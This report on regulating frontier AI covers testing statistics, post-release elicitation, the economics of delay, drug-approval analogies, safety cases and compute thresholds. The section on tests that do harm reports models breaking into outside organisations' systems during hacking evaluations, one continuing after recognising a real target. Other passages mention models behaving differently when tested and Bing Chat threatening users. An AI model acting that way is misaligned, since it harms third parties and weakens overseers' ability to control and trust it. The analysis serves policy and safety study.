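Rare failures matter most when a company will run a model millions of times. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) notes that engineers have known since at least 1993 that demonstrating a very small probability of failure takes very many trials.

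What a regulator really wants to know is how likely the model is to be dangerous after it has passed. This depends on how likely it was beforehand. Imagine 1,000 models, of which 50 (5%) have a dangerous capability, and a test with a sensitivity of 60% that never raises a false alarm. The test catches 30 of the dangerous models and misses 20. All 950 harmless models pass too, so 20 of the 970 models that pass are dangerous:

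$$P(\text{dangerous} \mid \text{passed}) = \frac{0.05 \times 0.4}{0.05 \times 0.4 + 0.95} \approx 2.1\%$$

Passing the test lowers the chance that the model is dangerous from 5% to about 2%, which is useful but far from showing that the model is safe. If half of the models were dangerous before testing, 29% of those that passed would be dangerous. Passing the same test should therefore reassure people less as models become more capable.

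Testers sometimes dismiss clean results too quickly. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how much evidence such a result provides. Suppose a model complies with none of the 520 harmful requests in a benchmark. This result favours a compliance rate of 0.5% over one of 1% by about 14 to 1, which is fairly strong evidence. But it favours a rate of 0.05% over one of 0.1% by only 1.3 to 1.

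As a harm gets rarer, testing for it soon takes too many trials to be practical. Kaur calculates that once the higher of the two rates falls below about 1 in 70,000, even 100,000 clean trials would not halve the odds that the higher rate is the true one. Kaur doesn't claim that help with weapons is this rare, and nobody has good measurements. But if it is, a regulator should stop asking for larger benchmarks and look for another kind of evidence.

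Testers can establish that a model has a capability if it completes an attack and they can reproduce it, but a failure shows only that the model failed with the tasks, tools and limits they used. Somebody else may find a way to make it succeed.

### Repeating the wrong test

All of these calculations assume that the model's success rate in the test is close to its success rate in the situation people care about. If the model can attack the hospital's old medical software but the test contains only modern web servers, it might fail every one of a million trials. Using the rule of three, the testers would conclude that the model succeeds less than 0.0003% of the time, but that conclusion would apply only to the web servers.

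Bean and colleagues give an example of how tasks can mislead. Some mathematics exams forbid calculators, so the exam writers choose numbers that are easy to work with. A benchmark that reuses those questions will not predict how a model does with large numbers, however many times the model takes the test.

Repeated attempts may also fail for the same reason. If a model lacks a tool it needs for a task, 50 attempts are closer to one independent trial than to 50. A tester who reports 500 failures from 50 attempts at each of ten tasks has learned about only ten situations, which is much weaker evidence than the formula suggests. Bean and colleagues found that only 16% of the benchmarks in their review used estimates of uncertainty or statistical tests to compare results, so readers often can't tell how much weight a score deserves.

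A better-designed test can be far more informative than a longer one. Kaur imagines a team of testers who would succeed in 90% of attempts if the model were dangerous, but only 10% if it were acceptably safe. One failed attempt by this team would be as informative as about 4,400 prompts that produced no harm in an ordinary benchmark looking for a harm that occurs once in 1,000 prompts. If the team would succeed 90% of the time against either model, a failed attempt would provide no evidence about which one it was testing. These figures are invented, and a real team would have to measure its success rates on models whose abilities it already knew.

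*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) presents a way to estimate from ordinary tests how often people will get a harmful output after release, when no test request crossed the chosen level of risk. The method measures how likely the model is to give the harmful answer to each request, then extrapolates from the highest of these probabilities. In trials on information about 19 substances, with as few as 100 test requests, it made much smaller errors than a standard statistical method. This helps when a test misses rare behaviour by chance, but testers still have to know which output they are worried about and test with requests like those that people will actually make.

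### Better tools and prompts after release

A test before release uses the tools and techniques that exist at the time, but users will go on inventing new ones. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) made an early attempt to measure how much such techniques improve a model. They reviewed more than a dozen and asked how much more training compute a developer would have needed to get the same improvement.

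"AI Capabilities Can Be Significantly Improved Without Expensive Retraining" reviews techniques for improving a model after its initial training. Most of them improved performance by more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have, and some by more than a twentyfold increase would have. When a technique required additional training, it typically cost less than 1% of the original run. One example is Toolformer, a small language model that researchers trained to use a calculator, a search engine and a few other tools. This took about 0.1% of the compute used to build the model. Afterwards, it did better on some tests of facts and arithmetic than GPT-3, which had taken about 20 times as much compute to train.

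Davidson and colleagues took these figures from other people's experiments and had little confidence in any single one. The gains were also often narrow. A calculator, for example, helps a model with arithmetic but little else. But the low cost matters to a regulator because it lets many more people improve a model than can build one.

The models in that review are now very old, and developers have since built many of the techniques into their products, but further gains are still possible. In the newer experiments by McFadyen and colleagues, just letting models submit more than one answer raised scores on all five benchmarks, by 6 to 17 percentage points. On Humanity's Last Exam, extra submissions added about 9 points when the models received no feedback, and about 25 when they were told whether each answer was right.

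Unlike a student in an exam, an attacker can often check whether an attempt succeeded, because an attack on a computer either works or it doesn't. AISI likewise found the largest gains from extra computing in areas where models can check their own work, such as code and hacking.

A model can become more dangerous after release even if nobody develops a new technique for using it. As the price per token falls, people with less money can afford to run the model on enough tokens to get its best performance. If testers dismissed an attack because it would cost $100,000 to run, they would have to reconsider when the cost fell to $1,000.

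Davidson and colleagues suggested a safety buffer, so that protective measures start before a model reaches a level considered dangerous. For example, if a 30% success rate would be dangerous and testers expect better tools to triple the rate, they should act at 10%. The size of the buffer is hard to choose because it has to cover techniques that nobody has invented yet, but a very large buffer would trigger protective measures for many models that never become dangerous.

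### Tests and real use

People also use models in ways that tests don't reproduce. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which researchers trained language models to sound warmer. This made them 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice or endorsing conspiracy theories, but hardly changed their benchmark scores. In another study, models that had done well on medical benchmarks gave some unsafe or ambiguous answers in a set of more than 300,000 real interactions. Models also sometimes detect that they are being tested and behave differently than they would in ordinary use.

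Tests can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. A test may give the model advantages a real attacker would lack, as AISI's did when it left out active defenders and let the model start inside the network. According to ITPro, AISI's hacking tasks also cover only some of the abilities a real attack requires. Multiple-choice questions can inflate scores too, because a model may find the right answer by a shortcut.

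Generous scoring has a similar effect. McFadyen and colleagues allowed a model up to 999 submissions and gave it credit if any was correct. When they counted only the first or last submission, which is closer to how most people use a model, scores fell on most benchmarks. The difference matters more for advice on making a weapon, where a novice might not be able to pick out the one correct answer, than for hacking, where the attacker can see which attempt worked.

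Having an ability is also different from using it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that a successful test is weak evidence about when a system will attempt the task on its own, how reliably it will succeed, or whether the setting would allow serious harm. A regulator who treated every laboratory success as a prediction of disaster would needlessly hold back many useful models.

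Still, tests before release did reveal serious capabilities in 2026, and the results led Anthropic to restrict access to Mythos Preview. The restriction was imperfect, since a small group of unauthorised users reportedly got in on the day the company announced it (SiliconANGLE, *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model*, 2026). But with weaker tests, Anthropic might have released the model to everyone.

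### When the test itself does harm

In July 2026 two leading developers disclosed that models had broken into other organisations' computer systems during internal tests of how well the models could hack.

On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published on 26 August, dates the intrusion to the days after 10 July. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, the models ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, accessed some internal data and downloaded four private collections of code. They also broke into OpenAI's systems.

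OpenAI had missed earlier signs of trouble. In late May, one of its teams noticed that models were reaching the internet when they weren't supposed to. A security alert followed on 27 June, but the staff on duty let the test continue. The company began stopping the tests on 19 July, after another alert. It then locked away the weights of the model most responsible, delayed its largest training runs and postponed the release of its next model, Astra. In August, the attorney general of Alabama sent the company a subpoena.

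OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search the records of 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reports that its models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. The earliest incidents were in April. In the most serious case, the models got into a database holding several hundred rows of real data. Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests on 23 July and notified the three organisations four days later. The two it managed to reach had not noticed the unauthorised access.

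The companies explained the incidents differently. OpenAI said that its models had acted against the goals of their tasks, and called the episode a "warning shot". Anthropic considered its cases closer to an operational failure, because it had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding with an outside testing company had left a connection open. But it acknowledged that one model kept attacking after recognising that its target was real. Axios reports that Meta has since disclosed a similar case.

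Anthropic's incidents involved six runs, or about one in 23,500 of those it searched. The runs differed too much for this to be a reliable estimate of the risk, but a company can run tests for months without seeing a problem this rare. At that rate, even 1,000 runs would have had only about a 4% chance of including an incident.

These incidents show that a model can cause harm before it reaches the tests required for release. OpenAI never intended to release the research model that did most of the damage, so a rule that applied only to releases would not have covered it. A rule could require testing earlier, before internal use, but testers would still have to run the model to find out whether it was safe to use.

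Better elicitation can make this problem worse. Both companies had reduced the usual safeguards to measure what the models could do, and OpenAI found that the models working with the most computing power drove the incident. Anthropic says the safeguards on its public models would have blocked what its models did in the tests. So a regulator who requires more demanding tests also needs rules for containing them. At a minimum, these rules could require developers to check every internet connection before a test begins, monitor the test as it runs, and stop it if a model gets out.

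## When waiting is worth its cost

Tests take time, and people go without a technology while its developer or regulator waits for the results. Economists have asked since the 1970s when waiting is worthwhile, at first about wilderness and pollution. Their answer depends mainly on whether people can undo the harm and whether they will learn anything by waiting.

### The value of keeping a choice open

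The idea goes back to Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and to the French economist Claude Henry, who published a similar result the same year. The OECD's *Quasi-option value* explains it with a forest that could become farmland. An owner who keeps the forest this year can still clear it next year, but an owner who clears it now can't get it back. Meanwhile, scientists may find something valuable in the forest, such as useful genetic information. Someone who compares only "clear it now" with "keep it forever" will clear too readily, because that comparison leaves out the option of waiting to find out.

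"Quasi-option value" is the amount by which waiting beats the better of the two immediate decisions. It doesn't depend on a dislike of risk, since even someone who cares only about average results should sometimes wait.

Publishing an AI model's weights is like clearing the forest. Suppose a new model would bring benefits worth $10 billion in each of two years. There is a 5% chance that it is dangerous, in which case releasing it also causes a loss of $500 billion that nobody can undo. In billions of dollars, releasing it now is worth on average

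$$10 + 10 - 0.05 \times 500 = -5$$

Never releasing it is worth 0, so a regulator who had to decide today would refuse. But suppose a one-year test would show for certain whether the model is dangerous. Waiting gives up the first year's benefit, and the regulator then releases the model only if it is safe:

$$0.95 \times 10 = 9.5$$

Now replace the perfect test with one that has a sensitivity of 60% and raises no false alarms. A dangerous model passes 40% of the time, and releasing it brings a benefit of 10 and a loss of 500:

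$$0.95 \times 10 + 0.05 \times 0.4 \times (10 - 500) = -0.3$$

This is slightly worse than never releasing the model. A sensible regulator would therefore refuse the model even if it passed, and a test that cannot change the decision is useless. For a sensitivity of $s$, the gate is worth having only if

$$9.5 - 24.5(1-s) > 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad s > 0.61$$

A smaller loss changes the answer completely.

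| Option | Value if the possible loss is 500 | Value if the possible loss is 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Release now | −5 | 15 |
| Never release | 0 | 0 |
| Wait for a perfect test | 9.5 | 9.5 |
| Wait for a test with 60% sensitivity | −0.3 | 7.7 |

If the possible loss is only 100, even a perfect test costs 5.5 more than it saves. The 60% test is the best option only when the loss is between about 343 and 485. The regulator should release the model at once if the loss is smaller than that and refuse if it is larger.

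The example favors immediate release because the model is useful for only two years, so a year's delay loses half of the benefits. If the model were useful for ten years, releasing it now would be worth 75 and waiting for the 60% test would be worth 77.3, so waiting would be better. The two-year version is more realistic for a single model, since AI companies often replace their models within a year or so, and the ten-year version is more realistic for a lasting technology.

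### Harms that build up with use

Clearing a forest is all or nothing, but many harms accumulate gradually, as with carbon dioxide or asbestos. In *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000) asked whether a society should use less of a substance that may turn out to be toxic because it expects to know more later. In their model, the damage depends on how much people use over two periods, and scientists learn more about the danger in between.

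Expecting better knowledge later gives people reasons both to use more of a technology today and to use less. They can use more because they will be able to cut back if the news is bad. But their later use, and so their exposure to the danger, will vary more with what scientists find, which gives cautious people a reason to use less now, much as someone with an uncertain income saves more.

Which effect wins depends on $v(x)$, the value that people get from consuming an amount $x$. In the main cases that Gollier and colleagues could solve, better information justifies using less today only if

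$$-\frac{v'''(x)}{v''(x)} \;\geq\; 2\left(-\frac{v''(x)}{v'(x)}\right)$$

The left side measures "prudence", the strength of the motive to save against an uncertain future. The right side is twice the usual measure of risk aversion. In a standard family of value functions, where a single number $\gamma$ describes risk aversion, the left side is $(\gamma+1)/x$ and the right side is $2\gamma/x$, so the condition holds only if $\gamma$ is at most 1. Published estimates of $\gamma$ range from 0.1 to 100, so the theory doesn't determine whether the condition holds.

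In one simulation with $\gamma = 0.5$, better information cut the best initial use from 10 units to 4. The best initial use fell below 2 units when people could not remove the substance faster than it decayed naturally. With $\gamma = 2$ and no such limit, better information raised the best initial use.

The prospect of knowing more soon is a good argument for precaution when the decision is a single irreversible step, such as publishing a model's weights. It is a weaker argument when the harm grows gradually with use, as with students' reliance on chatbots.

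### When people learn only from use

The value of waiting in the two-year example came entirely from the test. If nobody can discover the danger without releasing the model, the regulator learns nothing by waiting a year. Releasing the model a year late is then worth $10 - 25 = -15$, which is worse than releasing it now because the danger is the same and the benefit is halved.

Staged access may do better. Suppose the developer gives the model to 10% of its users in the first year, the loss is in proportion to the number of users, and this small release is certain to reveal any danger. If the model is safe, people gain 1 in the first year and 10 in the second. If it is dangerous, they gain 1 and lose 50, and the developer stops there:

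$$0.95 \times 11 + 0.05 \times (1 - 50) = 8$$

That is almost as good as the perfect test. However, if one criminal among the early users could cause the full loss of 500, the small release would be worth −14.5. It would also be a bad choice, worth −11.8, if it had only a 10% chance of revealing the danger, because the developer would usually still release a dangerous model to everyone.

### Acemoglu and Lensman's case for slow adoption

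*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) applies this kind of reasoning to a whole economy. Each sector, such as banking or education, can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that grows more productive each year. The new technology may lead to a disaster, and some sectors that have adopted it by then will be unable to switch back.

Nobody knows at the start whether a disaster is coming, but every year without one makes it less likely. If $\mu(t)$ is the probability after $t$ years that a disaster is still to come, and $\lambda$ is the yearly rate at which it would arrive, then

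$$\frac{\mu(t)}{1-\mu(t)} = \frac{\mu(0)}{1-\mu(0)}\,e^{-\lambda t}$$

In their numerical example, the initial probability of a disaster, $\mu(0)$, is 20%, and if a disaster is going to happen, it takes 20 years on average. After 20 years without one, the probability has fallen to about 8%, and after 40 to about 3%.

A sector should switch to the new technology once the immediate gain exceeds the expected loss. The expected loss is the chance of a disaster at that moment, times the chance that the sector will be unable to switch back, times the amount it would then lose. Sectors where the technology could do little damage should therefore switch early, while the others wait.

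The resulting pace of adoption is very slow. If the old technology grows by 2% a year and the new one by 2.6%, it takes about 40 years for every sector to adopt the new one, and almost 60 if the new one grows by 3.8%. Faster growth slows adoption in Acemoglu and Lensman's model because they assume that a more capable technology does more damage when people misuse it. Fast growth also puts most of the benefits far in the future, so a delay of a few years loses relatively little.

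These figures depend heavily on the assumptions. With future values discounted at 4% a year, a permanent loss that grows by 2.6% a year is worth about 71 times its first year's amount, and one that grows by 3.8% is worth 500 times its first year's amount. The initial 20% is also rough. The economists got it by doubling the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts. If the damage in a sector would be smaller than the technology's output there, faster growth becomes a reason to adopt sooner.

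Acemoglu and Lensman also show that private companies will adopt a new technology too quickly if they bear only part of the damage. This is the usual argument for regulation, and it doesn't depend on the exact number of years. They suggest taxing the technology's use or keeping it out of the most dangerous sectors until it looks safe enough.

### Gans's case for learning by doing

Acemoglu and Lensman assume that people learn about the danger over time, at the same rate whether every sector uses the technology or none does. They argue that people can gradually recognise many misuses without widespread adoption, but they accept that people might also learn from early use.

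Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, changed that assumption. In his two-period model, society chooses what share of the economy uses AI in the first period. If AI is harmful, the chance that anyone notices equals that share, rising from zero when nobody uses AI to 100% when the whole economy does.

This favours fast adoption when people can stop the harm. In the two-year example, suppose a dangerous model does damage of 250 each year and the developer can withdraw it after the first. Releasing it to everyone is now worth

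$$0.95 \times 20 + 0.05 \times (10 - 250) = 7$$

instead of −5, because a bad first year prevents a second. A perfect laboratory test would still be better, at 9.5, if one existed.

Gans compared the two ways of learning with a world where nobody learns anything. "Optimistic" here means expecting the technology to do more good than harm even if nobody learns more.

| How people learn | If they can reverse adoption | If they can't reverse adoption |
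|---|---|---|
| From use | Adopt faster | Optimists adopt more slowly, some pessimists faster |
| From time or laboratory work | No change | Optimists adopt more slowly, pessimists make no change |

In both models, an optimist should slow down when adoption is irreversible. A pessimist may have reason to try the technology to learn about it, but only in Gans's model and only if the expected harm is not much larger than the benefit. In the two-year example with an irreversible loss of 500, no first release of any size is worth more than 0 under Gans's assumption about learning.

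In *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, published by Project Syndicate, Gans recommends small-scale experiments instead of a pause. His own model gives little support for them, because a trial with 1% of users would have only a 1% chance of exposing a harm. The case for small experiments is stronger if the developer can choose informative cases and watch them closely, since the chance of exposing a harm can then exceed the share of users in the trial.

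People probably learn about different AI dangers in different ways. Testers found before Claude Mythos Preview's release that it could write exploits, so waiting taught them something about that danger. Gans points out that laboratory work is less useful when the effect depends on how people respond. For example, a chatbot might discourage students by making their homework pointless, or it might give them a personal tutor, and researchers would have trouble showing in a laboratory which effect is larger over several years. The case for delay is therefore stronger for help with cyberattacks or weapons than for effects on schools and jobs.

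A regulator may not know which way of learning applies, and the companies that do know may not want to say. In *Robust Technology Regulation*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024) looked for rules that give the regulator the best guaranteed result however learning works. The rules they favour resemble regulatory sandboxes, which set limits but leave the company free to stop if it gets bad news.

### The evidence dilemma

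The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the regulator's problem an "evidence dilemma". AI systems change faster than evidence about their risks emerges. Governments that act early may adopt unnecessary or even harmful rules, but if they wait for conclusive evidence, the harm may happen before they get it.

The report warns that acting too soon may also entrench ineffective measures, so both acting and waiting may have effects that are hard to undo. The OECD makes a similar point about climate change, where money spent on cutting emissions may be unrecoverable and the warming caused by delay may be irreversible. A regulator who wants to keep options open should therefore prefer rules that expire or are easy to revise.

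Some researchers and politicians want strong evidence before governments restrict AI. In 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed the AI safety bill SB 1047, arguing that regulation must rest on empirical evidence. The investor Martin Casado wants governments to keep the existing rules until they understand what risks AI adds to those of other computer systems. In a 2024 article, Rishi Bommasani and sixteen co-authors asked for a high standard of evidence before "highly committal policy". Such a standard is sensible where the policy would be expensive or hard to undo, and many feared harms have not yet occurred.

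*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) replies that too high a standard of evidence can prevent governments from getting that evidence, because companies hold much of it and choose what to publish. When Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some of its users in 2023, for example, the company fixed the problem but never published a report explaining the behaviour. A good safety record can also mislead. The space shuttle Challenger had flown nine successful missions before it broke apart on its tenth.

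Casper and colleagues add that the tobacco and fossil fuel industries called for more research as a way to delay regulation. That is a reason to look closely at who is asking for evidence, though a company that benefits from delay may still be right that the evidence is weak.

The two camps are closer than they seem. Casper and colleagues want governments to begin with rules that produce information, such as reporting requirements, which commit a government to much less than a ban does. *Advancing Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Ho et al., 2025) also calls for policy that helps generate evidence. According to the Harvard Business School AI Institute, the article treats deciding what counts as credible evidence as the first hurdle, because fields have different standards. Health policy relies on randomised trials, for instance, while economics also gives weight to forecasts and theoretical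 models.

In the two-year example, raising the test's sensitivity from 60% to 80% would raise the value of waiting from −0.3 to 4.6. A rule that achieved this by giving testers more access would be worthwhile if it cost less than 4.6, since the alternative is to refuse the model, which is worth 0.

The example also suggests that no single standard of proof suits every danger. If a perfect test is on the way, waiting is better than immediate release once the chance of danger exceeds about 2% for a possible loss of 500, or about 11% for a possible loss of 100. In both cases a regulator needs far less than proof, but does need some reason to think that the chance is that high.

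### Rivals, investment and lives

With a perfect test, waiting in this example is worth 14.5 more than releasing now, assuming nobody else releases a similar model during the wait. If a rival does release an equally dangerous model, people get the same benefits and face the same danger, so the first developer's wait achieves nothing. If there is a 90% chance of that, the expected gain from waiting falls to 1.45.

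Waiting could increase the danger by giving less careful rivals an advantage, unless a rule binds every developer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that a company that delays a model for more testing may lose customers to less cautious competitors, and that countries face a similar choice.

Regulation can also discourage people from developing a technology. Gans cites a study by Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo, which found that patenting of medical implants fell by 35% after a possible extension of product liability. Some of the lost inventions might have been dangerous, so the figure doesn't measure the harm to patients. But a company that expects a long wait for approval may likewise decide not to start, and the example leaves out that loss because it counts only one lost year of benefits.

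Delaying a release may lead to deaths. Suppose a new model would help doctors save 20,000 people a year, but there is a 5% chance that releasing it causes a disaster. Waiting a year for a perfect test saves lives on balance only if the disaster would kill more than 400,000 people. A less sensitive test would raise that threshold. Officials may also underestimate the harm from delay because nobody can identify the patients an earlier release would have saved, while the victims of a bad decision to release would be easy to identify.

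## Approval before release and what triggers it

Drug agencies have for decades made companies wait for evidence before releasing a drug, so many proposals for regulating AI borrow from them. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) calls the agencies' method "approval regulation". The regulator makes a firm test its product, then uses the results to decide whether the firm may release it. Because the regulator can refuse, firms have a reason to test more than they otherwise would, and to test in the way the regulator wants.

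### How drug approval works

A company first tests a new molecule on animals. In Phase I trials it gives the drug to healthy people to check for basic toxicity, and in Phases II and III it gives the drug to patients to find out whether it is safe and effective. The company then sends a large dossier of results and manufacturing data to the agency, which approves or refuses the drug. After approval, the agency can require further trials, collect reports of side effects, change the label or take the drug off the market.

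The United States built this system in response to disasters. In 1937 a company sold a new liquid medicine that it had tested for flavour, appearance and fragrance, but not for toxicity. The medicine contained a chemical used as antifreeze and killed more than 100 people, as *Certified Safe* (Salvador, 2024) recounts. The next year Congress required companies to submit evidence that a new drug was safe, but gave the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) only 60 days to object.

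Thalidomide, a sedative that many pregnant women took for morning sickness, caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, mostly in Europe. Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, kept it off the American market by repeatedly asking for better evidence. In 1962 Congress gave the agency 180 days to review a new drug application and required trials to show that the drug was effective as well as safe.

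Kelsey first doubted the drug because she thought the evidence of its safety was thin, and she then noticed a report of nerve damage in patients. Because the company had to prove the drug was safe, she could hold it back before anyone had identified its worst effect, birth defects. This is the best precedent for requiring approval before release to guard against unforeseen dangers.

The 1962 rules also had drawbacks. The economist Sam Peltzman estimated in 1973 that they had cut the number of new drugs by more than half. The rules may not explain the whole decline, since the number had begun to fall before 1962 and fell in Britain too. In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge companies fees and hire more reviewers, which shortened the wait. Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated in 2008 that faster reviews had saved patients the equivalent of 140,000 to 310,000 years of life, and that patients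 had lost at most 56,000 to drugs later withdrawn as unsafe. A regulator can therefore reduce the harm from delay by hiring more staff. But most of the cost of approval comes from the trials, according to Carpenter and Ezell, and a faster review doesn't shorten those.

The system is weaker after approval. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of the follow-up research that companies had promised for drugs approved in 2008. Five years later, the companies had fulfilled 26 of 85 commitments and submitted results for another 8. Some trials take longer than five years, but a company that can already sell its drug has less reason to hurry. An AI regulator that approved a model on the promise of later tests might have the same problem, and models, unlike pills, can gain abilities after release.

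### Whether the conditions hold for AI

Carpenter and Ezell argue that approval works for drugs because of conditions that took decades to develop, and that AI did not clearly meet those conditions in 2024. AI has since come closer to meeting some of them.

To approve a product before release, a regulator must be able to define it. The pill a patient swallows contains the same molecule as the pill in the trial, so the agency can pool results from thousands of patients. AI still meets this condition badly in 2026, because a model changes whenever somebody trains it further or connects it to new tools, and there is no good rule for when a changed model becomes a new one. For example, the version of Claude Mythos Preview that Anthropic's partners received did better at simulated attacks than the version AISI had tested first.

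The firms are much easier to identify. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, count five to ten at the frontier in the United States, and the cost of training keeps most others out. However, companies that build products on a model also make choices that affect its safety, often knowing less about it than its developer does. There are far more of these companies, especially when the developer has published the weights.

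Drug agencies know roughly what can go wrong, and they have standard ways to measure harms such as liver damage and estimate their probability. Carpenter and Ezell think the lack of anything similar for catastrophic AI risks may be the most important obstacle to approval regulation for AI. They compare AI testing to the stress tests of American financial institutions before 2008, which did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. Testers have since become much better at measuring some AI dangers, particularly hacking, but this doesn't help with dangers that nobody has identified.

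Outsiders can also observe drug trials. Hospitals and independent statisticians take part, and the agency sees the results on roughly the same schedule as the company. AI developers run many of their tests on their own computers, so a regulator might never learn that a test took place. Government testers now examine some models before release, which is an improvement. But OpenAI let its hacking tests continue for weeks after the first warning signs in 2026, and a regulator relying on OpenAI's reports would have known even less than the company's staff did. In banking, by comparison, American agencies employed more than 60,000 examiners in 2022.

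Finally, the regulator must be able to enforce its decisions. Doctors and insurers help keep unapproved drugs off the market, but AI has no equivalent. Training a frontier model takes so many chips that data centre owners could notice it. But *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that governments rely on developers' own figures for computing power and have no independent technical way to check them. A company could also use an unapproved model internally without telling anyone.

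By this measure, AI meets only the condition about firms reasonably well, but Carpenter and Ezell don't conclude that approval is impossible. Under a 1906 law, the American government could act against most drugs only after they were on sale, and the present drug approval system took most of a century to develop. Regulators could likewise use lighter rules for AI to learn what to test and how. But the first serious mistake made while learning this way might be irreversible.

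### What a developer would have to prove

*Frontier AI Regulation*, by Markus Anderljung and 23 co-authors, starts from "the unexpected capabilities problem". This problem is worse because developers cannot reliably prevent misuse of a released model and because models spread quickly. In 2023 Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA model only to researchers who applied, but within a week people had posted the weights on public websites.

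The proposal has three parts. Experts would write and update safety standards. Developers would register and report their work, so that officials would know what was being developed. The government would enforce the standards by imposing fines or, for the most dangerous work, by requiring a licence to release a model and perhaps to develop one.

Under these standards, a developer would test a model during and after training, let outside experts examine it, and reassess it whenever somebody discovered an important new ability. The developer would have to keep looking for unforeseen capabilities, but would not have to prove that the model has none. It might also have to avoid large jumps in capability from one model to the next, since smaller jumps should make big surprises less likely.

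*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) describes a safety case as a reasoned argument, with evidence for each claim, that a system's risks are acceptable where people will use it. Reviewers assume the system is unsafe until the argument convinces them. Industries such as petrochemicals turned to safety cases after accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, when critics said fixed design rules gave companies too little reason to assess safety as a whole.

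Buhl and colleagues sketch a developer's argument that its model lacks the ability to cause a catastrophe. Experts decide which abilities a catastrophe would require, and tests show that the model lacks them. The argument allows for a year of better tools and prompts, plus some further training. If the model improves by more than that, the developer has to write a new argument. The target is a chance of less than one in ten million per year of an event that kills at least 1,000 people.

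Observation alone could not show this, because by the rule of three it would take about 30 million years without such an event. The figure therefore depends on the argument, which depends on the experts' list of dangerous abilities. The developer has to defend that list, but the reviewers may be no better at noticing what it leaves out. Critics in other industries say that safety cases give false assurance because they are so hard to write and review well, and there is little evidence on how well they work. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) calls it an open question whether safety cases suit a technology that changes as fast as AI.

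Some proposals would require a safety case before training. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, suggests that companies could begin by notifying the government of a large training run, later submit a risk assessment, and eventually need permission similar to that required for a rocket launch. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, also describe developers making their case before development starts. At that stage developers can only forecast what the model will do, and their forecasts can cover only abilities that somebody has thought of.

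*Certified Safe* makes better use of the forecasts. It adapts the US Federal Aviation Administration's process for approving new aircraft designs, and would cover any model whose developer plans to use more than $10^{26}$ arithmetic operations in training. The developer would apply for permission to train, with estimates of how capable the model will be at several points during training. As training proceeds, the regulator would set requirements for release, and the developer would plan experiments to show that the model meets each one. The regulator would check the results before approving the model, and would state how the developer may use it.

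Estimates made during training could reveal something about unforeseen capabilities. Suppose a developer predicts that its half-trained model will solve 20% of a set of hacking tasks, and it solves 60%. The regulator then knows that the developer doesn't understand what the training is producing, which is a good reason to pause and look for other surprises. An accurate forecast is less informative, because the model might still have abilities that the tasks didn't test.

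In *Bounding the Black Box*, Levy and Perl (2026) want society to say openly how much failure it will accept. A public authority would set a maximum failure rate, $\delta$, and the conditions under which it applies. The developer would then use samples to calculate an upper limit on the system's true failure rate, without having to reveal how the system works. In aviation, a critical function such as flight control must fail no more than once in a billion hours. Levy and Perl apply the same standard to a car's emergency brake, which has to recognise pedestrians despite glare or a scratched lens.

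Such low rates are very hard to demonstrate. Part of the method relies on Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a sample average is likely to be from the true average. To be 99% confident that the true rate is at most $\delta$, a tester who relied on this inequality would need at least

$$n = \frac{\ln 100}{2\delta^2}$$

independent samples. If $\delta$ is one in a billion, $n$ is about $2.3 \times 10^{18}$, which would take some 73,000 years at a million tests per second. Simply counting failures would be quicker, but would still require 4.6 billion trials without a single failure. Levy and Perl offer the brake as a proof of concept and have not certified a real one.

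Their certificate does not cover behaviour outside the chosen conditions or deliberate attacks. That may be acceptable for a brake, which has one job, but people use a general-purpose model for whatever they think of, including crime. A capability that nobody has thought of will usually lie outside the certified conditions, so the developer would not have to prove anything about it.

### Choosing a trigger

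Whatever the developer has to prove, the law must say which developers or models have to go through the gate.

| Trigger | What it catches | What it misses | How it dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Large training runs, before they begin | Small but capable models | Better methods let capable models slip under it, while cheaper chips bring in ordinary ones |
| Size of the developer | A large company's work as a whole, including internal use | Dangerous models from small companies | Slowly, as costs fall |
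| Measured capability | Capable models of any size | Abilities that the tests miss | As models outgrow the tests |
| Hard cap on compute | Every system above the cap, whatever it can do | Dangerous systems below the cap | It has to come down as methods improve |

### Training compute

Existing laws mostly use training compute as the trigger, with thresholds such as $10^{25}$ or $10^{26}$ operations. A developer can calculate how much compute it will use before training starts, and few companies reach the thresholds. Belfield accepts that regulating capabilities would be more direct, but points out that people often learn about them only after training. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) also favors compute, because tests for dangerous capabilities do not cover unknown ways of failing.

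Ball and Ramakrishnan describe how quickly such a threshold can fail. California's SB 1047 would have applied to models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations. In September 2024, the month the governor vetoed the bill, OpenAI released o1, which did much better at mathematics and programming because it reasoned for longer before answering. A smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at programming, though it almost certainly fell below the threshold.

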